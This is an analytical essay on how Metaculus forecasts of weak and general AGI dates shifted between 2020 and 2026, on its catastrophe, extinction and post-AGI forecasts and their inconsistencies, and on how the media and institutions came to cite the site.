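| 21 April 2022 | 30 January 2032 | 9.8 | – | – |
| 19 June 2022 | 9 January 2029 | 6.6 | – | – |
| July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | 6.7 | 28 June 2036 | 14 |
| September 2022 | – | – | 30 July 2043 | 21 |
| 9 December 2022 | 30 October 2027 | 4.9 | – | – |
| 24 March 2023 | around mid-2025 | just over 2 | about 2033 | 10 |
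| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | under 3 | October 2031 | over 8 |
| Probably late 2024 | 21 October 2027 | about 3 | 31 July 2032 | about 8 |
| Early 2025 | late 2026 | about 2 | 4 April 2030 | 5.1 |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 1.7 | July 2032 | 6.9 |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 2.0 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
| February 2026 | – | – | April 2033 | 7.1 |
| Spring 2026 | April 2028 | about 2 | September 2032 | 6.5 |
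| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 0.9 | 8 November 2030 | 4.0 |

A forecast date can move later even as the time left until it shrinks. Between spring 2023 and October 2026, the weak median moved about 20 months later, from January 2026 to September 2027. But three and a half years had passed, so weak AGI went from nearly three years away to ten months away. It could therefore be correct to say both that forecasters have pushed AGI back and that they think it is closer.

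### Three falls in a year

The weak question's first date, about 2050, means little because it came from only about 20 people, and with so few, the newest five forecasts would have had about half of the weight. The median was 2032 by August 2020, then rose to 2047 by October 2021. A commenter under Leong's post wondered whether people had become less optimistic because OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4, but nobody there had a firm explanation.

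The first big fall came in April 2022. On 12 April Leong gave the date as 2036, six years earlier than before, and expected that recent papers were the reason. Six days later Astral Codex Ten gave it as 2033 and noted that the fall had coincided with three AI releases. These were OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, Google's large language model PaLM, and DeepMind's model Chinchilla. The Chinchilla paper suggested that developers could train better models with the same computing power.

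The date was still moving quickly the next day, 19 April. New Savanna recorded it as November 2032 at about 2 p.m. and 14 June 2032 by 4:42 p.m. On 21 April it reached January 2032, about where it had been in 2020.

By 19 June the median had dropped another three years, to January 2029. In May, DeepMind had released Gato, a single model that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. One forecaster wrote in a forum comment that Gato had moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026. They had thought that AI might be able to do all the weak question's tasks long before anyone bothered to combine language and games in one system, and Gato mostly removed that doubt.

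ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, seems to have had surprisingly little immediate effect on the forecasts. At the end of October, Metaculus's median date for weak AGI was in 2028, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a separate forecasting tournament. On 9 December it was 30 October 2027. New Savanna checked whether ChatGPT had moved the date and concluded that any effect was small.

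The last part of the fall came around the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Ten days later, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported a forecast of weak AGI in a little over two years. The Decoder later reported forecasts of January 2026 for weak AGI and October 2031 for AGI, and said recent advances, especially in language models, were probably the reason. These records have a gap between December and late March, so some of the drop may have happened before GPT-4 came out.

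The General AI median fell much less steadily. One forecaster noted that it stood at June 2036 at some point in July 2022, at July 2043 in September, and at March 2038 later on. It therefore moved seven years later in about two months, during a period that people usually describe as one long fall.

### Later, then earlier again

After the fall, the median date for weak AGI moved later again. Two copies, probably from late 2024, put it in November 2027 with 1,516 forecasters and in October 2027 with 1,523. The second copy also gives 31 July 2032 for general AI. By early 2025 the dates had moved earlier, to late 2026 for weak AGI and 4 April 2030 for general AI. A LessWrong analysis summarised by Longterm Wiki gives mid-2030 for general AI, so the April figure was probably not a one-day outlier.

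Both dates then moved later. By August 2025, the general AI date was more than two years later than in February, but most of that change reversed the earlier dip and brought the date back to July 2032. It then moved beyond its level before the dip, reaching June 2033 by late October.

The Metaculus forecast for general AI was still April 2033 on 26 February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, a stored copy of the page. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* listed September 2032 on 15 March, and by 26 October the forecast had moved to 8 November 2030. The forecast for weakly general AI was April 2028 in spring 2026 and moved about seven months earlier over the same period.

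The spread of the General AI forecast also narrowed. In October 2025 the interquartile range was almost 17 years wide, from October 2028 to June 2045. A year later it was about half as wide, from March 2028 to October 2036. The upper end had moved earlier by nearly nine years and the lower end by less than seven months. Forecasters took a lot of probability away from the 2040s without adding much to the next two years.

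The causes of these later moves are hard to identify. Metaculus lets users submit and vote on "key factors" for a question, but these are mostly events that might happen, such as a war between China and Taiwan, and don't explain why the date moved in a given month. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, argues that nearly everyone, including AI experts, underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. If Metaculus users did too, they had good reason in 2026 to predict an earlier date.

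### Evidence, newcomers, weights or wording

The obvious explanation for the fall in 2022 and 2023 is that people learned something about AI. If so, the dates should have dropped soon after important releases, on both questions, and among existing forecasters as well as new ones. This is roughly what happened. The weak median fell just after the releases of April 2022, fell again around Gato, and was lower still after GPT-4. The General AI median also fell by about 26 years between spring 2022 and spring 2023, though with a large swing in between.

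Scott Alexander already had doubts about this in his April 2022 Astral Codex Ten post. He wrote that, though he was no expert, the new systems didn't seem to him to be bigger breakthroughs than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E. He thought the past decade had produced four or five equally exciting developments, and he found it strange that this set should halve the time left, from 20 years to 10.

The new-evidence explanation also fits poorly with how the date moved in 2021. In the discussion under Leong's 2023 post, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern pointed out that the General AI date had drifted later throughout 2021, even though a lot of research that year supported the idea that larger models would keep getting better. He thought the trend reversed in December 2021, months before Chinchilla, PaLM or Gato. Another commenter replied that the data were too noisy to identify a month, and suggested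 that people may have started to notice chain-of-thought prompting (getting a language model to write out its reasoning before answering) around then.

ChatGPT's small effect is easier to explain. The product gave the public a convenient way to use abilities that people who followed AI closely had largely seen already, so forecasters who had reacted to the research in April had less to learn from it in November. One commenter under the same post argued that most other people could distinguish real progress from hype only by trying a system.

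### How much new forecasters could have done

The forecast may have moved earlier because new forecasters with earlier dates joined, rather than because existing forecasters changed their minds. Basil Halperin raised this possibility in a comment on Leong's 2022 post, and found that the number of forecasters on the weak question had gone from 284 to 354 in a month. Another commenter counted about 60 newcomers in a few days.

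Seventy newcomers among 354 people are only 20% of the crowd. With Metaculus's recency weights, though, they would have had about 87% of the weight if none of the earlier forecasters had updated. This makes a big difference to how extreme their views needed to be. Suppose the earlier forecasters together gave weak AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2036 and didn't change their minds. For the pooled median to fall to 2036, the newcomers would have needed to give it the following chance on average:

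| Weighting | Newcomers' share of the weight | Chance by 2036 they needed to give |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 90% |
| By recency | 87% | 51% |

New participants could have caused the whole first fall with quite ordinary opinions. With recency weights, they only had to think AGI was about as likely as not to arrive by 2036, whereas with equal weights they would have had to be nearly certain of it. The 40% figure is invented, but the general result doesn't depend much on it.

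These newcomers may also have been an unusual group. Many of the AI forecasters on Metaculus read LessWrong, according to Astral Codex Ten. In early April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of LessWrong and a prominent writer on AI risk, published an extremely pessimistic essay on the site about humanity's chances. Alexander said the essay contained little that was new about when AI would arrive, but that its emotional tone had strongly affected people. He worried about an information cascade, in which people treat one another's conclusions as evidence and a belief spreads without anyone learning much. He didn't know whether this had moved the forecast. The essay, the papers and the newcomers all arrived within a few weeks, so the timing doesn't show which of them, if any, moved it.

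However, new participants can't fully explain the fall. The forecaster who reacted to Gato had forecast on the question before, and so, presumably, had the site's best forecasters. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) asked users to predict the date top forecasters would give for AGI on that day. It seems to have been about the weak question, because the General AI question didn't exist when it opened. It resolved as June 2030. The ordinary community prediction two days later was March 2029, so the top forecasters' date was only about 15 months later. If newcomers alone had caused the fall, the top forecasters' date should still have been near 2042.

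The number of forecasters on the weak question roughly doubled between spring 2023 and late 2024, from 747 to more than 1,500, while the median moved later by nearly two years. This is further evidence that adding people does not simply make the date earlier. Who joins, and what they have just read, must matter more than how many people there are.

### What the weights and the criteria can explain

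Giving more weight to recent forecasts couldn't have started the fall, since Metaculus used the same formula in 2021, when dates were getting later, but it could have made the fall faster and deeper. If so, you would expect sudden moves followed by partial reversals, as people less impressed by the news eventually came back and entered their forecasts.

The five-month change in one afternoon fits this explanation, as does the General AI question's jump from 2036 to 2043 and back to 2038. The weak question fits less well. Between 19 June and 3 July, its median date shifted later by about ten weeks, but then it went on falling. If recency weights had mainly produced a temporary overshoot in April, the date should have regained some of those ten years by the summer, but it fell by another three.

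Forecasters might also have changed their dates because they reread the question. On the day of Leong's post, Ryan Carey warned that the weak question's criteria required one system to do four tasks that AI could already nearly do, which wouldn't be enough to automate all human work. A forecaster who had been thinking about human-level AI could have read his comment, checked the criteria, and moved their date a decade earlier without changing their view of the technology.

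The General AI date fell by about 26 years and the weak date by about 17. If rereading were the main cause, the weak date should have fallen much further than the General AI date, because the General AI question's robot and two-hour conversation tests were not close to being solved. The weak date did fall a little more as a proportion of the time remaining, by about 86% compared with about 76%. Rereading might account for some of that difference, but it can't explain why both dates fell so far.

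The explanations partly overlap. The forecaster who reacted to Gato was responding to new evidence, but they had read the criteria carefully from the start, so they gave more weight to a model that combined games and language than to a better image generator.

Most likely, the AI releases started the fall, and newcomers and recency weights then made it larger and faster than the change in the average forecaster's opinion. Metaculus could test this with its existing data by taking only the people who had forecast before March 2022, weighting them equally, and measuring how far their median moved over the next year. If it moved from 2042 to only 2035, for example, then much of the fall to 2026 came from changes in who was forecasting and how the site weighted them.

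### Why a good forecast shouldn't drift

Critics often point to the long fall as a sign that something was wrong with the forecasts. They argue that changes in a forecast should not be predictable. If you expect new information next month to raise your estimate by a certain amount on average, you should raise it by that amount now.

Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose you give AGI by 2035 a 40% chance, and a big test result is due tomorrow. If the result has an even chance of raising your probability to 60%, it must have an even chance of lowering it to 20%. If the alternative were staying at 40%, the average would be 50%, which should already be your probability today.

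In a comment under Leong's 2023 post, Gabe M fitted a straight line to the General AI medians and found that the predicted date had been moving earlier by 5.5 years per year. If that had continued, the predicted date would have matched the current date on 9 October 2025. Using only the data from 2022 onwards, the rate was 16 years per year and the dates would have matched on 31 October 2023. Forecasters who expected either trend to continue should have immediately changed their prediction to the date where it led.

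The General AI median followed neither line, falling by less than one year in total between spring 2023 and October 2026. Another commenter had warned that a straight line imposes a steady trend on the data, and that the same points could show one steep change in early 2022 with little movement afterwards. That reading fits the later data better. A fall that looks like a trend in hindsight is evidence of bad forecasting only if people could have known that it would continue.

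In April 2022 Yudkowsky mocked the forecasters for moving their date about five years earlier on evidence that hadn't changed his own view at all, and he later claimed credit for implying that they would do it again. A Metaculus user replied that this was a very easy prediction. The user gave an 80% chance that at some point in the next three years the General AI date would move at least five years earlier, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years later. Both happened. The date was volatile, but its direction wasn't predictable.

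The user conceded that the median sometimes moves in ways a careful forecaster would avoid, and said this happens because unpaid volunteers have too little time to keep thousands of questions up to date. That is a fair excuse, but it doesn't make the date more reliable.

### How a large move can be reasonable

Fairly small changes in belief can move a median date a lot. Suppose forecasters think there is a 35% chance that bigger versions of current models will be enough for weak AGI. They give weak AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2033 if bigger models are enough, and a 10% chance if they aren't. The overall chance of arrival by 2033 is then 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.1, or 34.5%, so the median is later than 2033 and could easily be 2042.

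Now several new models do better than expected, and forecasters judge that these results were two and a half times as likely if bigger models are enough as if they are not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that bigger models are enough rises from 35% to 57%. The chance of weak AGI by 2033 rises by about 15 percentage points to 50%. The evidence is useful but far from conclusive, yet it moves the median nine years earlier, from 2042 to 2033.

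A good forecast should move only so much on average. If changes in a probability are unpredictable, their squares add up to an average of p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known, where p is the probability today. Starting from 34.5%, that average is about 0.226. A single change of 15.5 points contributes about 0.024, or a tenth of it. One such jump is not a sign of overreaction, but ten before the answer was known would be more movement than the news should cause on average.

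The changes in the General AI forecast since 2025 look smaller when converted in the same way. A straight line between the published quartiles gives a rough estimate of the chance of general AI by 4 April 2030. It was 50% in early 2025, 38% in August 2025, 33% in October 2025 and 44% in October 2026. The forecast date moved more than three years later and then more than two and a half years earlier, while the probability stayed within a 17-point range. These are only four readings, and daily data would show more movement.

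### The effect of waiting

A median date also differs from a probability in that some drift is reasonable. Every month without AGI rules out some of the early dates that forecasters thought possible, so the median should gradually move later if nothing else changes.

If forecasters always gave AGI the same chance of arriving in any given year, the median would stay the same number of years away, and the date would move one year later each year. The weak date rose from 2032 to 2047 in about 14 months, so the passage of time could account for little more than one of those 15 years.

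Waiting explains far more of the recent changes. In the copy from early 2025, a quarter of the General AI forecast was on dates before 10 October 2026, and another quarter was on dates after April 2038. If forecasters had learned only that general AI hadn't arrived by October 2026, they should have dropped the first quarter and rescaled the rest. That would have moved the median to the point that originally had 62.5% of the probability below it, which was around 2033. The actual median in late October 2026 was November 2030, seven months later than in early 2025 but more than two years earlier than waiting alone would have made it. Forecasters had therefore become more confident in fast progress, even though the later median looks like a small loss of confidence.

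The weak question's median moved from April 2027 in August 2025 to April 2028 in spring 2026, but forecasters didn't need to have become more sceptical about AI for the date to slip by a year. In August 2025, they gave a 25% probability to dates before 9 January 2026. If they agreed that nothing had qualified by then, and learned nothing else, the median should have moved to roughly the second half of 2028.

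The General AI question is an exception in 2025. Even if forecasters had given a 10% chance to dates before late October of that year, the passing of those dates without AGI would explain at most about half of the forecast's move from April 2030 to June 2033. Some forecasters must have become more doubtful, or more doubtful people must have joined or updated their forecasts.

### Too slow or too fast

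Forecasts tend to keep moving in the same direction when forecasters react too little to news, and to reverse when they react too much. The weak question in 2022 mostly looks like a case of reacting too little. Its median fell from 2042 to 2036, 2033, 2032, 2029 and 2027, with only a brief pause. Forecasters who cut their date by ten years in April should perhaps have cut it by more.

But nobody could have been sure in April how Gato and GPT-4 would turn out. Two or three pieces of good news in a row can produce the same pattern without anyone reacting too slowly. This is also only one episode, and a few hundred people reading the same websites and reacting to the same events don't provide hundreds of independent tests.

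The changes in the General AI question's date look more like overreaction. In 2022 the date went from 2036 to 2043 and then back down to 2038, and between late 2024 and August 2025 it went from 2032 to 2030 and back to 2032. At least some of that movement was probably noise, since changes in the pace of AI progress don't usually reverse within months.

The forecasts for the two questions have also been hard to reconcile. Their dates were about 15 years apart before the fall in April 2022, and still 11 years apart, at 2027 and 2038, in the EA Forum discussion *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*. One participant couldn't see why the gap was so long when Metaculus forecast that superintelligence would arrive only about ten months after the first AGI. Another replied that people had pointed out this inconsistency at least twice before.

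An inconsistency between Metaculus's AI forecasts has shrunk over time. In March 2023, forecasters on a separate question expected superintelligence 42.6 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI gives about the end of 2028, roughly four years before the General AI date, even though a superintelligent system should also be able to pass the General AI tests. In October 2026, the superintelligence forecast was 28.1 months, which gives January 2030, about ten months before the General AI date. Adding medians is only a rough check, and just 357 people have forecast on the superintelligence question. Still, the smaller gap suggests that forecasters have gradually fixed a mistake they could have fixed in 2023 without any news about AI.

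The current General AI forecast has a median of November 2030, with a quarter of its probability before 26 March 2028. If that day arrives with no qualifying system and no other news, the median should move to about 2033. This new date could also mislead. A headline might report that forecasters had pushed AGI back by two or three years, although the median would have moved only because time had passed without a qualifying system.

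## The numbers on catastrophe and life after AGI

Metaculus also has forecasts about what could go wrong with AI and what the world might be like after AGI, most of them in sets of related questions. In July 2026 it listed 14 questions in its Ragnarök series on global catastrophes and 31 in a set called Five Years After AGI. Another of its sets, *AGI Outcomes* (2023), has 56 questions about the next century.

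### From catastrophe to near extinction

The Ragnarök series, named after the end of the world in Norse myth, began in October 2018 with *Ragnarök Question Series* (Tamay, 2018), an overview by a Metaculus user. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2021) defines a catastrophe as the human population falling by at least 10% within five years. Near extinction means that it also falls by at least 95% within 25 years. Ten percent of today's population is more than 800 million people, far more than died in either world war.

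The series splits the risk into three steps: whether a catastrophe happens by 2100, what causes it, and whether it kills nearly everyone. The community prediction for the first step, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), was 35% in about October 2025, with 413 forecasters. The last column of the table multiplies this by the forecasts for the other two steps, which come from copies dated between late 2024 and mid-2026.

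| Cause | Chance that it is the cause, if a catastrophe happens | Chance of near extinction in that case | Near extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 30% | 2.6% |
| Biotechnology | 23% | 7% | 0.6% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Other risks | 20.6% | 23.9% | 1.7% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Nanotechnology | 2% | 49% | 0.3% |

In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, 468 forecasters put the chance that a catastrophe, if one occurs, would be caused by AI at 25%. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), 309 forecasters put the chance that an AI catastrophe would nearly wipe out humanity at 30%. Given a 35% chance of a catastrophe from any cause, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.35 × 0.25, or about 9%, and the chance of one that nearly wipes out humanity is 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30, or 2.6%.

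The percentages for the causes add up to slightly more than 100%, even without natural pandemics. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because there could be more than one catastrophe before 2100.

Errors in a chain like this multiply. Suppose each of the three estimates is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are unrelated, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2. If they all go in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of 3.4, and the true figure could be as low as 0.8% or as high as 8.9%. Errors in the same direction are quite likely here, because someone who overestimates how powerful AI will become will probably overestimate both the chance that it causes a catastrophe and the number of people it kills.

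The forecast for the third step for AI has been especially unstable. The median in Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* was 68% with 226 forecasters. The Metaculus forecast was 22% in August 2025 and 30% by November. With the other two steps unchanged, a drop from 68% to 22% would lower the chance of near extinction from AI from 6% to 1.9%.

Tamay also published products calculated from the Metaculus Prediction, the older pooled figure that took account of forecasters' records. Between June 2022 and September 2023, the chance of near extinction from AI rose from 1.56% to 3.39%. The chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 3.06% to 6.16%, so the chance that such a catastrophe would kill nearly everyone hardly changed, at just over half. The chance of near extinction rose mainly because forecasters had come to think an AI catastrophe was more likely, which the final product alone doesn't show.

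Multiplying pooled forecasts can also give a different answer from multiplying each person's forecasts first and then pooling the results. Suppose half of a crowd thinks there is a 50% chance that AI would be the cause and a 60% chance that it would then kill nearly everyone, while the other half gives 5% to both. The averages are 27.5% and 32.5%, and their product is 8.9%. Multiplying first gives 30% for the worried half and 0.25% for the other half, which average about 15%.

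### The five years after AGI

Metaculus staff created most of the Five Years After AGI questions for a themed week in July 2024. In *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the organiser put the chance of doom at around 60%, but thought it worth planning for the case where humanity survives. Unless a question states otherwise, Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* tells forecasters to assume that AGI hasn't caused human extinction. The economic figures below therefore don't account for the possibility of extinction.

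These are the forecasts in the copy of Metaculus's list from 26 October 2026:

| Five years after AGI | Community prediction | Interquartile range | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are extinct | 1% | – | 168 |
| Human mind uploading has happened | 4.5% | – | 85 |
| US employment-to-population ratio | 39.7% | 17.7% to 55.6% | 28 |
| World economic growth per year | 7.41% | 3.38% to 11.6% | 35 |
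| People in extreme poverty | 6.47% | 3.19% to 8.26% | 35 |
| World GDP per capita, biological humans only | $25,700 | $19,000 to $36,200 | 18 |
| World GDP per capita, including digital humans | $23,800 | $17,900 to $33,700 | 17 |

About 60% of American adults have a job today, so the median implies that roughly a third of those jobs would disappear without replacement. At 7.41% a year, the world economy would double in about ten years, compared with more than twenty at recent growth rates.

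The questions close on 1 January 2036, which may be too early. If AGI here means the system in the General AI question, whose median date is 8 November 2030, the five years would end in November 2035. The crowd's forecast then implies nearly an even chance that they will end after the questions close, in which case Metaculus would have to extend the questions.

The median forecast from 357 forecasters is that superintelligence will arrive 28.1 months after weak AGI, with an interquartile range of 8.45 to 117 months. A year earlier, the median in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) was 32.6 months. The distribution has very long tails. When 320 people had forecast, Metaculus showed a 12.1% chance that the gap would exceed 50 years and a 1.2% chance that it would be less than about a day.

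### Five years and a century

The 1% extinction forecast assumes that AGI has arrived and covers only the five years that follow, so it isn't the chance that AI will ever cause extinction. If the risk stayed at 1% for every five-year period from 2030 to 2100, the total would be about 13%. The total could be much lower if the first few years are the most dangerous.

By contrast, the forecast for *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) covers every cause of extinction over the whole century and allows for AGI never arriving. It was also 1% in October 2025, with about 1,800 forecasters. The forecast for *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) was 2% at the time, with 142 forecasters.

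Those two figures were hard to reconcile. Forecasters on the General AI question then put the chance of AGI by June 2045 at 75%. If AGI meant the same thing in both questions, extinction within five years of AGI would alone have made the century figure at least 0.75 × 2%, or 1.5%, but it was 1%. The 1.5% leaves out nuclear war, pandemics and any AI disaster more than five years after AGI. Those later AI disasters matter a lot, since the median date for the last human death, if AI causes extinction, was February 2046, more than 12 years after the median date for general AI.

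*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay on the EA Forum, complains that Metaculus's risk forecasts contradict each other. At the time, the forecast chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.3%, while the Ragnarök forecasts implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%. These forecasts are logically compatible, because losing 95% of today's population would leave about 400 million people. Both could be right if only about 2.5% of such collapses ended in extinction.

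The more recent figures are more consistent with each other. The last column of the Ragnarök table adds up to about 5.7%. Forecasters on another question gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million. Multiplying the two gives about 1.2%, close to the 1% on the extinction question. The agreement may be partly luck, since only 44 people had forecast on the 22% question.

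Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) has much higher figures, including 50% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029 and 28% if it arrives in the 2030s. Existential risk usually includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction. A person could therefore believe both a 28% existential risk and a 1% extinction risk if they thought AI was far more likely to leave humans alive but powerless than to kill them all.

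### Scores that nobody would collect

Long-running questions already give forecasters little reason to try hard, and extinction questions also reward them for entering a number that is too low. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction within five years of AGI. If humanity survives, forecasting 10% earns a baseline score of +85 and forecasting 1% earns +99. If humanity dies out, the scores are −232 and −564. The honest forecast has the higher expected score, +53 compared with +32, but nobody would be alive to receive the negative scores, so the best strategy for scoring is to enter the lowest probability the site accepts.

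A commenter on the 2100 question recommended exactly this, in what they called a "pseudo humorous comment". In the discussion under Tamay's post, one person replied that hardly anyone would be motivated by points they might get in 2100. Another estimated a chance of roughly one in 10,000 that a user would be alive, Metaculus would still exist and the user would care. The first person conceded that the argument might have some force for shorter-term questions. This includes the five-year question, since users could receive points for it in the 2030s.

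In January 2025, the middle half of forecasts on Metaculus' *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* ran from 0.1% to 8%. The site doesn't accept probabilities below 0.1%, so about a quarter of the weight was on the lowest possible forecast. Some of these forecasters may have been following the joke's advice, but others may sincerely think extinction is that unlikely. People who worry about extinction are also probably more likely to forecast on it, which would bias the forecasts upward.

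### Small crowds and mismatched answers

Many of the Five Years After AGI questions have fewer than 50 forecasters. The American employment question has 28. With that number, Metaculus's recency weighting gives the newest forecast 11% of the total weight and the newest six about half, so a few people could change the figure considerably in an afternoon.

The growth question may already have moved this way. In an earlier copy of Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world’s real average annual* (2024), 32 forecasters had a median of 9.45%, with a quarter of the probability above 23.3%. By October 2026 there were three more forecasters, and the median was 7.41%, with a quarter of the probability above 11.6%. If none of the earlier forecasters updated, the three newcomers had about 27% of the weight. Economists disagree about whether AGI would cause growth of 20% or more a year,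 and the forecast seems to have changed a lot with very few new forecasters.

Separate small groups forecast the two figures for GDP per capita, so the forecasts may not be consistent. In October 2026 they were $25,700 for biological humans only and $23,800 with digital humans included, presumably meaning human minds running on computers. If both figures use the same total output, the second should be lower because it divides that output among more people. But the size of the gap implies one digital human for every 12 or 13 biological ones, or about 700 million given the 8.79 billion biological humans that Metaculus users expect.

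Yet forecasters gave mind uploading only a 4.5% chance of happening by then. In the other 95.5% of cases, there would be no uploaded people to count, so the two figures would be identical. Even if uploading always turned an above-median result into a very low one, the median would fall only to about $24,500.

In 2025 the order was the reverse of October 2026's. The forecast was $30,400 for biological humans on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be world GDP per capita* (2024), and $32,300 with digital humans included on its companion question. This is impossible if both figures use the same total. It could make sense if the first covers only what biological humans produce and digital humans produce more per head, but then the October 2026 order would mean that digital humans produce less. More likely, the two groups of 17 forecasters weren't identical, or they didn't compare their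 answers to the two questions.

The forecasts would be consistent only if both groups defined output the same way and made the same assumptions about the future number of digital humans. If total output is the same, the second figure in any scenario should equal the first multiplied by the biological share of the population. Someone who thinks uploading is very unlikely should enter almost the same curve on both questions.

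### Possible remedies

Metaculus could prevent some of these inconsistencies by asking the same people all the questions in a chain and showing them what their answers imply. A forecaster who saw that their three Ragnarök answers implied a 6% chance of near extinction might decide that one was wrong. This would be fairly easy, but forecasters still wouldn't get a score before 2100.

Reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasts against another group's forecasts, did well in the experiment by Karger and colleagues. It would give forecasters a score sooner, even on extinction, but it needs a good proxy for the truth, which is hard to find for such questions. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, experts gave extinction about ten times the probability that superforecasters did, so the same forecast could score well against one group and badly against the other.

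Metaculus could also score people on nearer events that should change their view of the distant risk. Suppose someone gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance, and would raise this to 27% if a certain warning sign appeared by 2030 and lower it to 17% if it didn't. In 2030, Metaculus can score their forecast of the warning sign, but it still can't check the 27% and 17% estimates, which connect the sign to the catastrophe.

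*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that such signs would do little to resolve the disagreement. Its participants disagreed about AI risk and looked for questions resolving by 2030 that might explain why. The median pair of forecasts differed by 22.7 percentage points, and learning the answer to one of the best questions would be expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points. Better indicators may exist, but these participants had a strong reason to look for them.

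The organiser of the Five Years After AGI week made the simpler suggestion that forecasters explain their reasoning in comments. The organiser was happy to defer to the community prediction on short-term geopolitics, but thought readers should examine the reasoning behind some long-term forecasts before giving them much weight. By October 2026 the question on employment had four comments, the one on growth had three, and the one on GDP per capita for biological humans had none.

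## How Metaculus became a source that others cite

Journalists mentioned Metaculus for years before many of them quoted its AGI dates. In May 2019 a Wikipedia reviewer accepted an article about the site, calling it "marginally notable". Four years later another editor posted eleven links to press mentions on the article's discussion page, *Talk:Metaculus*. They include a Nature news story, a 2018 Harvard Business Review article on what people mean by "likely", and an April 2020 Vox article on coronavirus models. Only one, from Our World in Data, is mainly about when AI will arrive.

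People on the rationalist and effective-altruist forums were quicker to quote the AGI dates. In April 2022, Leong's post and Astral Codex Ten both treated the fall in the weak AGI date as news. Forum users also applied the dates to practical decisions. In *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a discussion of career advice, one reader cited the weak and general dates, and another replied that nobody had ever shown crowdsourced forecasts to be valid for questions like these.

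The dates reached a wider audience through Our World in Data, a site that publishes charts and articles on global problems. *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (Roser, 2023) compared surveys of AI experts, a study by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, and forecasts from Metaculus, whose users gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2040. Roser wrote the article for Our World in Data in November 2022, and the World Economic Forum republished it three months later.

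Research organisations also started to use the figure. When Epoch AI, a research institute, combined several judgement-based forecasts of AI timelines, it gave Metaculus a weight of 0.23, more than it gave AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, and less than it gave Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, includes Metaculus among five groups of forecasters, with figures from December 2024 and January 2025.

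Other institutions have used different forecasters, or have used Metaculus for subjects other than AI. The Economist's annual issue on the year ahead has used Good Judgment, a firm that employs superforecasters. *The experts' best bets* (2021), in The World Ahead 2022, includes probabilities from the firm, and a Good Judgment page stored by Longterm Wiki shows that the 2025 issue featured them too. The best-documented government use of Metaculus is about disease. Metaculus (2025) reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had included pooled probabilities in its outlook for the 2024–25 respiratory disease season.

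Think tanks have worked with Metaculus to get forecasts on topics they study. Metaculus ran a tournament on Chinese AI chips to support research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, with questions such as whether a Chinese firm would place a large order for domestic chips. In October 2025, Metaculus and RAND, a large American policy research organisation, launched a forecasting challenge with $10,000 in prizes.

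In 2026 Astral Codex Ten argued that it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously but easy to persuade rationalists and effective altruists, who are the people most involved in AI safety. If so, Metaculus's AGI forecasts could influence AI policy and grants through these readers even if few officials cite the forecasts.

### Outreach to journalists

Metaculus has worked to get its forecasts into the news. Dempsey reported in *Metaculus Year in Review 2022*, her letter to users, that the company had helped embed forecasts in more than 800 news articles. Its partner was Improve the News, a project of the physicist Max Tegmark, who had founded FLI with Aguirre and others. Metaculus also published 40 essays with embedded forecasts that year. Dempsey listed "cameo appearances" in The Atlantic, the Washington Post, BBC News, the Financial Times and other outlets, but did not say which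 forecasts they had used.

In June 2023, *christian's Quick takes* (christian, 2023) on the EA Forum announced a button for embedding a live Metaculus chart on any website or blog. Metaculus also has a page for journalists and an API that lets other software fetch its data.

Some journalists have partnered with Metaculus. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 with Vox's Future Perfect Team* invited users to forecast the same questions as Vox's writers and said the crowd's pooled answers would appear on Vox's website. Metaculus' *Forecast in the Understanding AI Series with Timothy B. Lee* announced questions based on Lee's newsletter about AI. These partnerships may produce better questions, since reporters know what readers want to find out. But forecasts that Vox publishes from its own joint project aren't independent evidence that journalists trust Metaculus.

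Metaculus said in February 2025 that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and the journalist Matthew Yglesias had cited it. A year later, Improve the News was still listing Metaculus forecasts as claims, including "a 40% chance that OpenAI will file for an IPO by 2026". Without the original question, a reader can't tell whether "by 2026" means by the start or the end of that year.

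### Why the date is easy to quote

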